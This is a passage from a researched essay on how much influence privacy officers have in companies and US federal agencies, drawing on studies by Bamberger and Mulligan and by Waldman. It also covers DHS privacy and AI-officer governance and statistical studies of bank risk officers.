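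A 2004 amendment let French companies appoint a "correspondent", who dealt with the CNIL, the data protection regulator, and spared the company much of its registration paperwork. The correspondent lacked the German officer's protection from dismissal, and several interviewees thought this made the post weaker. But French officers were gaining influence when Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed them. The CNIL was replacing paperwork with surprise inspections, which rose by half in 2012, and publishing the results. Its 2010 ruling against Acadomia, a private tutoring company, got wide press coverage. One officer cited the risk to the company's reputation to persuade the chief executive to pay for automatic audits and for pop-up messages in the boxes where staff typed comments. A recently appointed correspondent issued two or three formal alerts a year to senior managers and said they corrected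 each problem within a month.

The United Kingdom appears only in the later work. The pair told Solove that British privacy leads came from lower levels of management than their American and German counterparts, and that British companies gave privacy less weight in their decisions. But they saw officers in the United Kingdom, France and Spain moving towards the German and American model.

### Why officers were strongest under such different laws

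German law covers almost all processing of personal data and requires a company to have a privacy officer, while American law does neither. Bamberger and Mulligan think the results were similar because companies in both countries had to interpret the law themselves, whereas French and Spanish regulators kept that task. A French officer who knew all four countries in the 2013 study thought that Germans and Americans saw compliance as a process, and that the French and Spanish looked for a formal outcome. This would explain why German officers felt able to comply and Spanish officers, who worked at least as hard at the rules, did not.

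The explanation also depends on groups other than the regulator. American campaigners could challenge companies through the FTC's workshops and complaints procedure, and German works councils could negotiate over employees' data. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that such groups make a company's reputation depend on more than legal compliance. The officer who deals with these groups becomes useful by telling the company about objections that few other executives know.

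Companies in Spain faced large fines, bad publicity and active consumer groups. Those pressures raised the profile of privacy but did not give most officers much say over products. Officers suspected that customers and consumer groups often used privacy complaints to win compensation in other disputes, and the regulator held no meetings where the two sides could discuss good practice. Such pressure gave companies more reason to set aside money for fines or hire a lawyer than to let an officer change a design.

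The British result fits the explanation less well. The legal scholar Francesca Bignami, whose work Bamberger and Mulligan cite, groups Britain with Germany as countries that rely on self-regulation. If leaving companies to interpret the law were enough, British officers should have been more senior. A comparison of five countries that differ in many ways can't show which difference mattered most.

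The German statute seemed to help, though it was not enough. Some officers valued the independence it gave them, and most of the features found in American companies were slightly more developed in German ones. On this evidence, a legal mandate gives an officer a position to build on, but outside pressure determines whether executives take the position seriously.

### The risk of joining high-level debates

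Officers in companies and in government warned that taking part in strategic discussions can make colleagues less willing to cooperate on everyday work. Mulligan and Bamberger write in *The Modern Privacy Function* that an officer who argues about privacy at the top of an organisation makes it look like a contested policy choice, with consequences for politics or profits. That picture of privacy may be accurate, but the officer needs engineers and product managers to share unfinished plans, and they may stop doing so if they see the officer as an opponent.

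The warning drew partly on Bamberger and Mulligan's research in United States federal agencies, a subject they had already covered in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008). One interviewee said, "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent". Others wanted privacy to be a routine part of the organisation's procedures, so that it would not need a political fight each time.

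German officers also had to weigh independence from business units against early information about their work. A few kept all their privacy staff in one central unit because they thought people working for a business unit could not judge it independently. Most accepted some loss of independence to get information earlier. One multinational had outsourced the role of German privacy officer, and its privacy head elsewhere in Europe did not know the new officer's name.

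Mulligan and Bamberger suggest that the chief officer argue for privacy at the top while trained employees in the business units, whom colleagues regard as part of the team, handle it day to day. They doubt that a law requiring companies to have a chief privacy officer would produce this arrangement by itself. Dividing the work this way would not entirely remove the conflict, because the chief officer uses information from those employees in arguments with their managers.

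### Leaders describing themselves

Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies with a strong reputation for privacy, so their findings describe what some companies achieved, not what was usual. Regulators, campaigners and journalists are most likely to recommend an officer they have met, which favours officers who spend a lot of time outside the company. This could partly explain the American figure of half the working week. The selection could also explain part of the contrast with 1994, because Smith's seven companies are being compared with a group picked for its reputation.

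Bamberger and Mulligan used the same method in every country, which makes the international comparison somewhat more reliable. The officers whom experts considered the best in France and Spain had much less influence than their German and American counterparts. The samples were small, and Bamberger and Mulligan say they could not generalise from the differences they found among Spanish companies.

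Most of the evidence also comes from officers describing their own work. Company documents can confirm that 300 employees were trained, but not how often those employees changed a product. Officers had reasons to present their jobs as important and to prefer flexible law, which makes companies depend on their judgement. The project received funding from Nokia, Intel and a consumer privacy fund, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals helped with the European research. The accounts may still be accurate, but interviews with engineers at ordinary companies would be a stronger check. Waldman (2017) argued in *Designing Without Privacy* that officers at the top cannot embed strong privacy norms in a company by themselves.

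The research did not measure how well companies protected personal data. Its closest evidence of an outcome is the book's opening story, about the internet company Yahoo. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information about the identity of Shi Tao, a dissident journalist, who then went to prison. Lawsuits and a hostile congressional hearing followed. Several years later, Yahoo fought the National Security Agency's demands for customer information in the secret American intelligence court. Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove that the law had not changed in the meantime, but that Yahoo had given its privacy and law enforcement staff more power and resources and set up a human rights programme. Yahoo had also been through a public scandal and was now dealing with a different government, so the case does not show how much the staff influenced its decision.

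## What researchers saw inside technology companies

If chief privacy officers shape products, the engineers who build them should have noticed. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, began asking them in 2016. He explained in IAPP's *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground* that he wanted to build on Bamberger and Mulligan's work, and that he suspected privacy also needed engineers' support.

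### Interviews, conferences and three unnamed companies

Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and web designers at companies ranging from Google and Facebook to start-ups and online retailers. He also interviewed 14 private-firm lawyers whose work included privacy. *Designing Without Privacy* draws on interviews with 40 of these people.

Waldman began with people he could reach through acquaintances and asked them to suggest others. This method, called snowball sampling, tends to produce interviewees who resemble one another, so he also approached strangers at technology conferences. In the end, only about a third of the interviews came from introductions. All but one interviewee wanted some anonymity, some because they were looking for a new job in the industry. The sample included no African American technologists. He does not claim that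 his interviewees represent all designers or lawyers, and he calls his conclusions modest.

For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman studied privacy staff and the vendors that sell them compliance software. He recruited interviewees at privacy conferences, sent out a survey and watched vendors demonstrate their products. Because people often give interviewers flattering answers, he also followed the webinars and trade journals in which privacy professionals advise one another.

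For his book *Industry Unbound*, Waldman also observed work inside three companies, where he attended meetings and watched staff design products and write privacy policies, according to ZDNET's *Industry Unbound, book review*. The research took nearly four years and included 125 interviews, according to legal scholar Paul Ohm's review for Jotwell. Waldman does not name the companies, which probably helped people speak freely but prevents anyone else from checking what he saw.

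### An impact assessment with only one answer

European law requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. In principle, staff describe the plan, work out how it could harm the people concerned, and consider safeguards and alternatives. The company can then change the plan or drop it.

In *Ari Waldman Interview*, Waldman told Solove that staff at two of the companies he observed had reduced this assessment to a small chart that engineers kept on their desks. Engineers at one of them had instructions to "just check 'no'" in every box, which recorded that their work posed no privacy risk. When Waldman asked the privacy professionals and lawyers who had written the document why it was so short, they replied that they "had to make things easy for engineers who don't understand privacy".

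Suppose the thermostat company used this chart. In June, an engineer working on the service that sells estimates of when houses are empty would tick "no" for every item. The company would then have a completed assessment on file, but the privacy officer, who had a formal right to be consulted, would have learned nothing about the plan.

At the real company, the privacy office's own staff helped produce a procedure that kept them uninformed, though nobody had abolished or overruled the office. In his wider research, Waldman tries to explain how people who care about privacy end up doing this.

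### How a privacy office loses influence

Part of the explanation is a narrow idea of privacy. Bamberger and Mulligan's officers talked about customers' trust and expectations, but many of the engineers Waldman interviewed thought privacy meant giving users notice, and many others equated it with encryption. *Plus ça change*, Cofone and Lalande's review of Waldman's book, quotes a product manager who told him that privacy meant "making sure everything we do is secure up and down the line". Security keeps outsiders away from data but doesn't limit what the company does with it, so the thermostat company could encrypt every estimate and still sell it to an insurer.

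Engineers also told Waldman that they needed objectives they could write code for. Customers' expectations are hard to turn into code, so privacy training tended to leave them out.

Privacy staff can work from a narrow definition of privacy without believing in it. Waldman spent more than a week with the privacy team of a medium-sized company. Nearly all of the team's many policies, reports and reviews concerned giving customers more choice. Its "comprehensive" review of the company's products covered only privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. Yet when team members explained why they had gone into privacy work, they described something much broader than choice. When Waldman asked about the difference, they mostly defended the work, for example by saying that readable policies increase trust. An interviewer who had not also read the documents would have learned only about the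 broader view.

In the introduction to *Industry Unbound*, Waldman attributes the mismatch largely to management. Executives set the privacy team's agenda, lawyers choose legal strategies that rest on a narrow definition of privacy, and employees learn that the company rewards deference. In the book's chapter *Privacy Compliance*, Waldman (2021) adds that many privacy professionals have come to accept ideas of privacy that suit companies as common sense.

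The word "risk" can cause a similar shift. An impact assessment should look for risks to customers, but the privacy professionals Waldman observed talked about the risk that the company would face an investigation or a lawsuit. A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many of the privacy programmes he had seen dealt mainly with dangers to the organisation, such as fines or having to testify before Congress. Waldman accepts that talking this way gets executives' attention, because European regulators can fine a company 4 percent of its global revenue. But a harm that customers are unlikely to discover poses little risk to the company, however serious it is for them.

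Privacy staff also tend to join the design process late, if at all. Few of the engineers remembered meeting one-to-one with a lawyer or privacy professional about their work. A former engineer at Google and Microsoft recalled having to "run our design by privacy, legal, and marketing", which suggests that a design already existed by then. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The employee believed that the privacy team did not want to get in the way, but was not certain.

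The checkpoint in these recollections stopped nothing. Checkpoints aren't necessarily weak, though, since the German privacy officer who controlled the release of project funding also worked through an existing approval process. It matters whether staff can refuse approval without damaging their own position, and whether they ever do.

Cofone and Lalande report that design teams left out privacy staff because some colleagues thought these staff lacked the technical skill to help and others saw them as obstacles to innovation. Companies also split products into small tasks, so each engineer could assume that privacy was someone else's job. The make-up of the teams may have added to the problem. Only 17 of the 90 technologists Waldman interviewed or observed were women, and he argues that women and members of marginalised groups are often more alert to dangers such as stalking. Without them,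 a team might not consider that someone could misuse information about when a house is empty.

Privacy staff also have financial and career reasons to be cautious. According to Waldman, managers move budgets away from privacy, isolate privacy departments and place advocates under superiors who stifle them. In *Power, Practice, and Performance*, another chapter of the book, Waldman (2021) concludes that companies "hobble privacy offices". He also cites an industry study which found that many companies regard the privacy department as a cost centre, which spends money without earning any. The budget of such a department depends on executives who are accountable for the revenue from product teams.

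A former chief privacy officer in Chicago described the personal side of this dependence to Waldman. Privacy officers served two masters, "the regulators and our bosses", and a chief executive who was pushed too far "could just as easily ignore me and sideline my office". Ohm writes that Waldman calls one result the "access trap", the belief that advocates should choose their battles so that colleagues don't cut them out of decisions. Each concession may be sensible, but after enough of them the officer still attends meetings and seldom objects.

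A privacy office with little influence over designs can still document its activity. Eleven of the 13 privacy compliance professionals Waldman interviewed agreed with an executive who told him, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Some vendors make this easier by selling forms that are already more than half complete. The IAPP's directory of privacy technology vendors grew from 51 companies in 2017 to 192 in 2018.

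Outsiders may then accept the documents as proof. A 2011 settlement with the FTC required Google to have an independent expert regularly assess its privacy programme. Waldman read a redacted version of the first report, from 2012. Its wording closely followed that of the FTC's order, and the evidence it cited was largely Google's own statements. The redacted passages may have contained more evidence, but readers of the public version could not tell whether the programme was strong or only described well.

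A regulator can hardly investigate a company that keeps no records, so keeping them is not a bad sign in itself. But records become misleading when managers judge the privacy office by how many it produces, because a form on which an engineer ticks "no" in every box counts toward the total whether or not the answers are right.

### Why Waldman and Bamberger and Mulligan disagree

Waldman first presented his findings as an extension of Bamberger and Mulligan's work. He argued that privacy chiefs might well have the vision Bamberger and Mulligan described, but that it had not yet reached the people designing the products. By the time of *Industry Unbound*, his views had moved further from theirs. Ohm calls the book a "respectful corrective" to the "sunnier conclusions" of the earlier research.

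Some of the gap comes from the choice of interviewees. Privacy chiefs know about the cases that reach their office, while engineers know how often nobody from that office contacts them. But in the arrangement Bamberger and Mulligan described, trained staff in the business units settle many privacy questions with managers, so engineers might never meet the privacy staff who changed the designs they work on. The choice of interviewees can't explain the whole gap, though, because Waldman heard similar complaints from privacy professionals, including a former chief, and saw the desk charts himself.

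The two projects also looked at different companies. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out firms with the best reputations for privacy in several industries. Waldman concentrated on technology companies, including start-ups, where collecting less data may reduce income. One New York start-up executive told him that data meant better targeting, more money and more investment. But his interviewees also included former employees of Google and Microsoft, which had plenty of privacy staff, so a lack of resources does not fully explain his results.

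Waldman found that companies did better at building privacy into design if they had faced strong intervention from a regulator. This agrees with Bamberger and Mulligan's view that the FTC strengthened privacy officers. It also suggests that the studies differ partly because regulators had confronted some of the companies and not others. It is harder to judge how far the findings apply outside technology because, as Cofone and Lalande point out, Waldman never defines the boundaries of the "information industry" he criticises.

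Timing may matter as well. Bamberger and Mulligan published their American interview results in 2011. Waldman began his research in 2016, the year the European Union adopted the GDPR, and continued as companies prepared for it and vendors rushed to sell them standard forms. If officers are most influential while nobody is sure what regulators want, as the theories suggest, their influence might have declined between the two studies. However, neither project followed the same companies over time, so the firms Waldman visited may always have been worse.

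The researchers probably differed most in what they counted as success. Bamberger and Mulligan looked at privacy officers' rank, staff, access to the board and role in strategy, and compared companies with those Smith studied in 1994, which had almost none of these. Waldman compared products with what privacy law seems to promise customers. An office that persuaded product teams to drop one harmful feature in ten would count as progress by the first standard but as a failure by the second.

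His examples of failure include the original version of the messaging app Snapchat, whose makers led users to believe that their pictures would disappear, although recipients had several ways of saving them. Another is the first release of the game Pokémon Go, which gained full access to the Google accounts of players who used them to sign in. These cases show that products with serious privacy problems reached the public, but not whether anyone inside the company had objected or what the product would have been like without a privacy office. If the office persuaded a team to abandon a feature, nobody could tell from the finished product. To measure an officer's effect, a researcher would need to compare plans before and after review, and neither project did this systematically.

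The accounts do conflict on one point. The officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed said that their trained colleagues got involved while designs could still change, but design teams at the companies Waldman visited regularly left privacy staff out. Waldman's evidence deserves more weight here, at least for technology companies, because he watched some of the work himself instead of relying on the people in charge of it.

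The interviewees also differed over vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan thought that open-ended rules made officers valuable, but several of Waldman's privacy leads wanted "clearer guidance from the FTC or from Congress". One serving chief privacy officer explained that a specific rule would make it possible to go to the executives and say, "look, we have to do this". Vague law may help officers whose superiors already listen to them, but those who have trouble getting heard benefit from a clear rule.

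### Solove's partial defence of privacy programmes

Solove, who has interviewed both sides, thinks that many privacy laws and company privacy programmes are "generally a good thing", but he also praised *Industry Unbound* and wrote that its criticisms "must be reckoned with". He asked Waldman whether privacy officers, audits and impact assessments were hollow by nature, or whether companies were using them wrongly or under the wrong conditions. Solove has a stake in the answer because he sells privacy training to companies and helps organise a conference for privacy professionals. Waldman had found some of his interviewees at the same conference.

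Waldman replied that "the very approach is flawed", however well-meaning the staff. He could not imagine a company's own employees running a programme that held it to account. He would let regulators see internal documents, monitor companies continuously and impose severe penalties, and would judge companies by whether their products protect privacy.

A year earlier, in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman had been more hopeful. He wrote that many companies' compliance structures did restrain abusive uses of data, and that law and practice could still change course. He also proposed that companies judge the managers of business units on results, such as whether a new product collects only the data it needs. Some of the privacy staff he interviewed suggested more resources, a seat at board level for the privacy chief, and moving privacy out of the compliance department.

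His fieldwork supports the earlier position better than the later one. Research inside three companies can show in detail how a programme fails, but not that every programme must fail. And if companies improved after regulators intervened, internal programmes can apparently work better under some conditions, a possibility Solove raised. But Solove offered no evidence in the interview that programmes usually do more good than harm.

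The two positions are closer in practice than in theory. A regulator who could read internal documents would discover that every box on a chart was marked "no", and a privacy officer could use that prospect as a strong argument for replacing the chart. Waldman also wants legal protection for privacy workers, whose jobs he considers precarious. That would help an officer like the one in Chicago, who was afraid to push the chief executive too far.

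In 2022, Ohm doubted that hiring good people was enough. He noted that Facebook had hired four prominent privacy advocates after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the company lost control of users' data, and saw little sign that they had changed its direction. His main evidence was the disclosures of Frances Haugen, a former employee, which he conceded were not primarily about privacy. Ohm thought that Waldman's book could help privacy professionals recognise the pressures on them. Waldman does not expect individual resistance to be enough, and proposes, among other things, a union of privacy workers.

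## Privacy and AI officers in United States government agencies

The effect of a privacy officer is easier to study in government agencies than in companies, because Congress often gives many agencies the same duty while their officers differ in rank, staff and independence. Neither Waldman nor Bamberger and Mulligan could show what a company's products would have looked like under a different privacy officer. But in their 2008 study of federal agencies, Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two departments carried out the same privacy duty for the same kind of technology.

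The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a computer system that holds personal information, much as European law now requires of companies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, told agencies to record in each assessment what they had changed as a result. Few people checked whether agencies complied. By the agencies' own figures for 2006, 16 percent of the systems that needed an assessment had no complete, current one. Nobody had yet challenged an assessment in court.

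### The electronic passport and US-VISIT

Both projects used radio frequency identification (RFID), which lets a reader pick up data from a small chip without touching it. In February 2005 the State Department proposed a passport whose chip would hold the details on the printed data page and a digital copy of the photograph. Someone with a hidden reader might collect these details without the traveller noticing, which is called skimming, or learn only that the traveller was American. The department's staff had discussed skimming as early as January 2003, but the department did not order tests until February 2005, several months after it finished its privacy assessment.

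That assessment was a page and a half long and did not mention the radio chip or identify any privacy risk. In the proposed rule, the department rejected encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could already see on the data page, although a traveller chooses when to show that page. After criticism, the department added shielding material to the cover, a code that locks the chip to unauthorised readers, and encryption. The launch slipped by a year. The department never examined whether a radio chip was the right choice.

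The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put radio tags in foreign visitors' arrival and departure forms as part of US-VISIT, a programme that recorded people entering and leaving the country. Each tag would carry only a number linked to a record in the department's database. The Office of Management and Budget had let agencies skip privacy assessments for foreigners' data. According to a later DHS revision of the assessment, the chief privacy officer nevertheless directed staff to assess the programme and to update the assessment as the programme changed. The two assessments that Bamberger and Mulligan examined were 8 and 33 pages long and used charts to set out the threats and safeguards. The privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, whose points influenced later assessments and the programme's design.

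DHS abandoned the tags in February 2007 because they failed at their main purpose, tracking who had left. Bamberger and Mulligan believe the assessments and the outside attention they attracted contributed greatly to the decision. However, DHS might have abandoned the tags for that failure even without a privacy office.

### Rank, staff and an outside audience

Bamberger and Mulligan give most of the credit to the position of Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the former DoubleClick officer who ran the DHS privacy office. The law required her post, but much of her authority came from how she and Secretary Tom Ridge interpreted that law. She reported directly to Ridge and belonged to his senior leadership team. The law required the privacy officer to prepare an annual report to Congress, which she took to mean that she could address Congress without clearance from the secretary or OMB. She kept DHS and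 the White House from editing her office's reports and assessments, except the annual report, which went through review.

Bamberger and Mulligan do not describe O'Connor Kelly as having any power to stop a programme. She could escalate disputes further than usual, to Congress, the press or the public. At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy, along with many other duties. A career diplomat held that post until May 2005, and it was then vacant for more than a year. The civil servants who did the daily privacy work had less authority. Officials designated under this arrangement sent their privacy reports to their own department's inspector general.

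O'Connor Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had worked on privacy at the Federal Trade Commission, while privacy offices elsewhere in government had grown out of units that handled records requests. Like the leading companies, she also put privacy officers in the operating divisions, and US-VISIT had its own privacy officer.

Finally, O'Connor Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up a committee of outside experts to oversee the department's privacy work. It met quarterly, chose its own agenda and questioned officials from across DHS. Only one member was a privacy campaigner, and the others came mostly from companies and universities. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research finding that people think harder about objections when they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. Congress and OMB were providing little oversight, so O'Connor Kelly had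 helped to create her own, but she needed the secretary's agreement to do it.

### How far two cases can go

The two departments differed in rank, staff and outside scrutiny, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. DHS was also a new department without settled routines, and its privacy office developed along with the rest of the department. Most of the information about how the office worked came from an interview with O'Connor Kelly herself, and Mulligan's law clinic had been trying to obtain the State Department's passport assessments. The paper presents its conclusions as preliminary.

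The documents are also less alike than the comparison suggests. Both US-VISIT assessments date from 2004, but DHS didn't publish its formal notice about the radio tags until July 2005. Many of those 41 pages therefore probably concern the wider programme, which also collected fingerprints and other biometric data. Still, the contrast extends beyond these projects. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2008), a campaign group, told the Senate that most State Department assessments were one or two pages long, while those at departments such as DHS ran to 25 to 35 pages.

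Despite one good assessment, DHS did not assess everything. In 2006, when an acting chief ran the privacy office, the department reported that 76 percent of its covered systems lacked a compliant assessment, the worst figure that Bamberger and Mulligan list. The State Department reported 151 percent compliance, which casts doubt on the reliability of these figures. Congress's auditors also found that DHS had developed a data-mining tool without assessing the privacy risks.

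The passport also improved without a powerful privacy officer. Public criticism led to encryption and shielding, but the criticism came after the department had chosen the technology. This evidence suggests that outside pressure can change a design by itself, and that an influential officer makes early change more likely.

### The Homeland Security office under new leaders

O'Connor Kelly's influence did not pass to her successor, although the office's legal mandate had not changed. Michael Chertoff, who followed Ridge as secretary, created a central policy office that took authority away from the privacy office. After O'Connor Kelly resigned, her job was vacant for ten months. It then went to Hugo Teufel, who had weaker ties to the privacy profession and whom Bamberger and Mulligan considered less willing to assert the office's powers. They recommended that Congress write the officer's independence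 into law, and pointed to a bill that would let the officer see all department records and require a report to Congress if the department removed the officer.

In March 2025 the second Trump administration cut the civil rights office at DHS. Bustillo (2025) reported that two senior Democratic senators had warned the secretary beforehand that the law required the office to exist. The office had about 140 employees, and two neighbouring ombudsman offices had about 100 and 40, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* entry on the cuts. In May a federal judge refused to pause the reductions. A statute can require an office to exist without guaranteeing it enough staff to do its work.

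The privacy office kept its chief but published much less. In *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* (2026), the technology news site FedScoop counted 24 privacy impact assessments in 2024, eight in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026, in the four categories it examined. A partial government shutdown that began in February 2026 may explain some of the drop. A shortage of new systems probably does not, since Congress had given DHS more than $191 billion in July 2025 and the department was planning large purchases of surveillance technology. FedScoop's *Secret Service reveals new surveillance system amid slowdown in privacy impact assessments* (2026) reported that by August, the department had published three new assessments that year, updated one and retired four.

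One of the new assessments covered Helix, a Secret Service system that combines surveillance video, facial recognition and licence plate data around sites such as the White House. The chief privacy officer approved it, although the assessment described many of the risks as only partly mitigated. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the assessment "valuable as a disclosure, but pretty weak as an actual check". He worried more about systems that DHS might be building without any assessment.

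Some officers reportedly lost their jobs over disclosure. FedScoop relayed a report by the magazine Wired that DHS had ousted privacy officers who objected to mislabelling records in a way that would have kept them from the public. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, writes that the department fired a records official at its border agency for releasing a privacy analysis of Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to check people's identity. If these accounts, one second-hand and the other from an advocate, are right, DHS punished the kind of openness that O'Connor Kelly had used to gain influence. The department's inspector general, another possible ally for a privacy officer, told Congress in March 2026 that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office's work.

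The Justice Department also lost a privacy officer. *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (NPR, 2026) reported that 17 states had given the department their voter rolls, which it planned to share with DHS. Federal law requires an agency to publish documents before it collects or shares personal information for a new purpose, and agencies usually prepare them with their privacy officer. The department had published none for the voter data when the officer, Kagle, resigned. He declined to comment, so his reasons are unknown, and a department official had told a court that it had not yet done anything with the data. In March, Kagle had still been publishing assessments for an unrelated database. An agency can therefore have an active privacy officer and not put its most disputed project through the usual privacy review.

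### Chief AI officers who can grant exceptions

In March 2024 OMB extended the model of a designated officer to artificial intelligence. Its memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer to coordinate their use of AI, promote it and manage its risks. By July at least 57 agencies had one, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

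The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the post of chief AI officer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than people who oversee "layers of bureaucracy". Under the replacement, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), they still oversee compliance but also "champion" their agency's AI goals. Both memorandums make the same officer responsible for promoting AI and overseeing its use.

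The rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, assess its effects and have the assessment reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. If a system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it.

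The chief AI officer's clearest personal power is to make exceptions. The officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Nobody below the officer can make that decision. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The officer may revoke a waiver at any time, and can also exempt a small, short pilot by certifying it.

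Refusing an exception is weaker than a veto, because the project can still go ahead if it meets the requirements. The officer can make it harder for a project to go ahead by overruling colleagues who have decided that its system is not high-impact. But the 2025 memorandum tells agencies to let trained officials accept the risk of a system "at the lowest appropriate level", and the duty to discontinue a system that breaks the rules falls on the agency. Young's version explicitly gave the chief AI officer a part in preventing the use of such systems. The officer was to set up controls with other officials and help them judge whether a system should receive its authorisation to operate, the approval that a government computer system needs before it runs. This role resembled the German privacy officer's check on software funding, but the 2025 memorandum leaves it out of the officer's list of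 duties.

Agencies could also give the decision to a board. The 2024 plan of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages government buildings and purchasing, had a board of senior officials decide on all AI that affected safety or rights. Both memorandums make the chief AI officer only the vice-chair of such a board, which is chaired by the agency's deputy head.

### Missed deadlines and changed labels

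Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using the systems that didn't comply. DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, did not update its public AI inventory until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened in the meantime to systems for which DHS had previously published no safeguards.

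Some systems changed category instead. The border agency decided that an identity-checking service for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the information it had published about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement relabelled a licence plate tool as a pilot, although DHS said it had been operational since September 2025. A pilot is exempt from the requirements only if the chief AI officer has certified it, and the list did not explain the change. Neither case proves that the officer approved a way around the rules, but the officer had the power to question both changes.

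Some changes did not weaken the rules. DHS raised an airport security screening tool to high-impact, and it justified one downgrade in writing. It also retired a system that scored immigrants on how likely they were to disappear while their cases continued. FedScoop reported no official reason for the retirement, so it is unclear whether the requirements led to it.

Other agencies were late as well. After the September 2025 deadline for publishing compliance plans and AI strategies, FedScoop (2025) could find only about 20 plans and 14 strategies across 22 agencies. FedScoop also reported that Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found gaps in the Small Business Administration's AI inventory. The agency showed the auditors an internal list of 21 uses from 2024 and said that, as of March 2025, all had ended, never started or been put on hold. The hold was partly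 to let the new chief information and chief AI officers set their priorities, after several changes in who held the top technology job. OMB's rules still required agencies to report uses they had ended within the past year.

GAO (2026) also criticised the OMB guidance that the officers work from, finding that it did not fully address eight of ten privacy problems that experts had identified in government use of AI. GAO suggested that OMB use the council of chief AI officers, or the equivalent council for privacy, to share solutions between agencies.

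Many of these problems fall to officials who also have other jobs. Both memorandums let an agency give the AI title to its chief information officer, chief data officer or a similar official with enough expertise. This can give an AI officer a budget and staff from the first day, but it also puts the person who buys and runs the technology in charge of overseeing AI, and makes that oversight depend on that person's job security. In February 2025 the government's personnel office stopped reserving chief information officer posts for career officials, arguing that they were not the kind of impartial or technical job that needed this protection, FedScoop (2026) reported. By late August 2026 the chief information officers of DHS, the Department of Transportation and the government as a whole were all leaving, according to *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026). The DHS official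 also ran the biometrics office and was acting head of information security, so his departure would leave three jobs to fill.

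## What statistical studies of bank risk officers found

Bamberger and Mulligan compared two government departments that differed in several ways at once, so they could not tell how much the privacy officer's rank mattered. Researchers who study banks can compare dozens or hundreds of organisations and adjust for many of the differences between them. American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) report their finances to the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in a standard format. Those listed on a stock exchange also publish reports that name senior executives and describe the board's committees. Risk is easier to measure in a bank than privacy is in a technology company, because a listed bank's share price drops on days when investors believe it has lost money or soon will.

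In 2010 Congress also created something close to an experiment when the Dodd–Frank Act required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to set up a risk committee on their boards. The Fed's rules under the Act, completed in 2014, added a chief risk officer at companies with at least $50 billion. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) lists the main requirements for both. The committee must be separate from the board's other committees, meet at least once a quarter under an independent chair, and include an expert in risk management. The officer must have experience of assessing risk and report directly to both the chief executive and the committee. None of these requirements gives the officer stop authority. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for a committee to $50 billion.

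### Strong risk departments and smaller losses

Many banks appointed risk officers long before the law required it, and the earlier studies compare banks that made different choices. Ellul and Yerramilli used the public filings of 72 listed companies to score the strength of each company's risk management for each year from 1994 to 2009. Together, these companies held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets in 2007.

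The score combines six facts. Four are whether the bank had an officer in charge of risk across the whole company, whether that officer was an executive, whether he or she was among the five best-paid people there, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in finance, and whether that committee met more often than the average committee. Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights with a statistical technique called principal component analysis, so they did not have to decide which facts mattered most.

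They compared each bank's score with its "tail risk" the following year, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days. The average bank's tail risk was 4.7 percent. Within the same bank over time, a typical-sized rise in the score (one standard deviation) went with a 13 percent reduction in tail risk, which would bring that average down to about 4.1 percent. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller falls on their worst days during the crisis of 2007 and 2008.

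A cautious bank might choose both safe loans and a strong risk department, so a study could credit the department with the effects of the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian debt crisis had weaker risk departments in the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences in culture, but not of a change in attitude that leads a bank to cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year.

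To deal with that possibility, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk departments between 1998 and 2000. Banks with higher predicted scores also had lower tail risk. The test is valid only if similar-sized banks' choices had no other connection to a bank's later risk. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but thought such changes mattered and were very hard to separate from the effect of the risk department.

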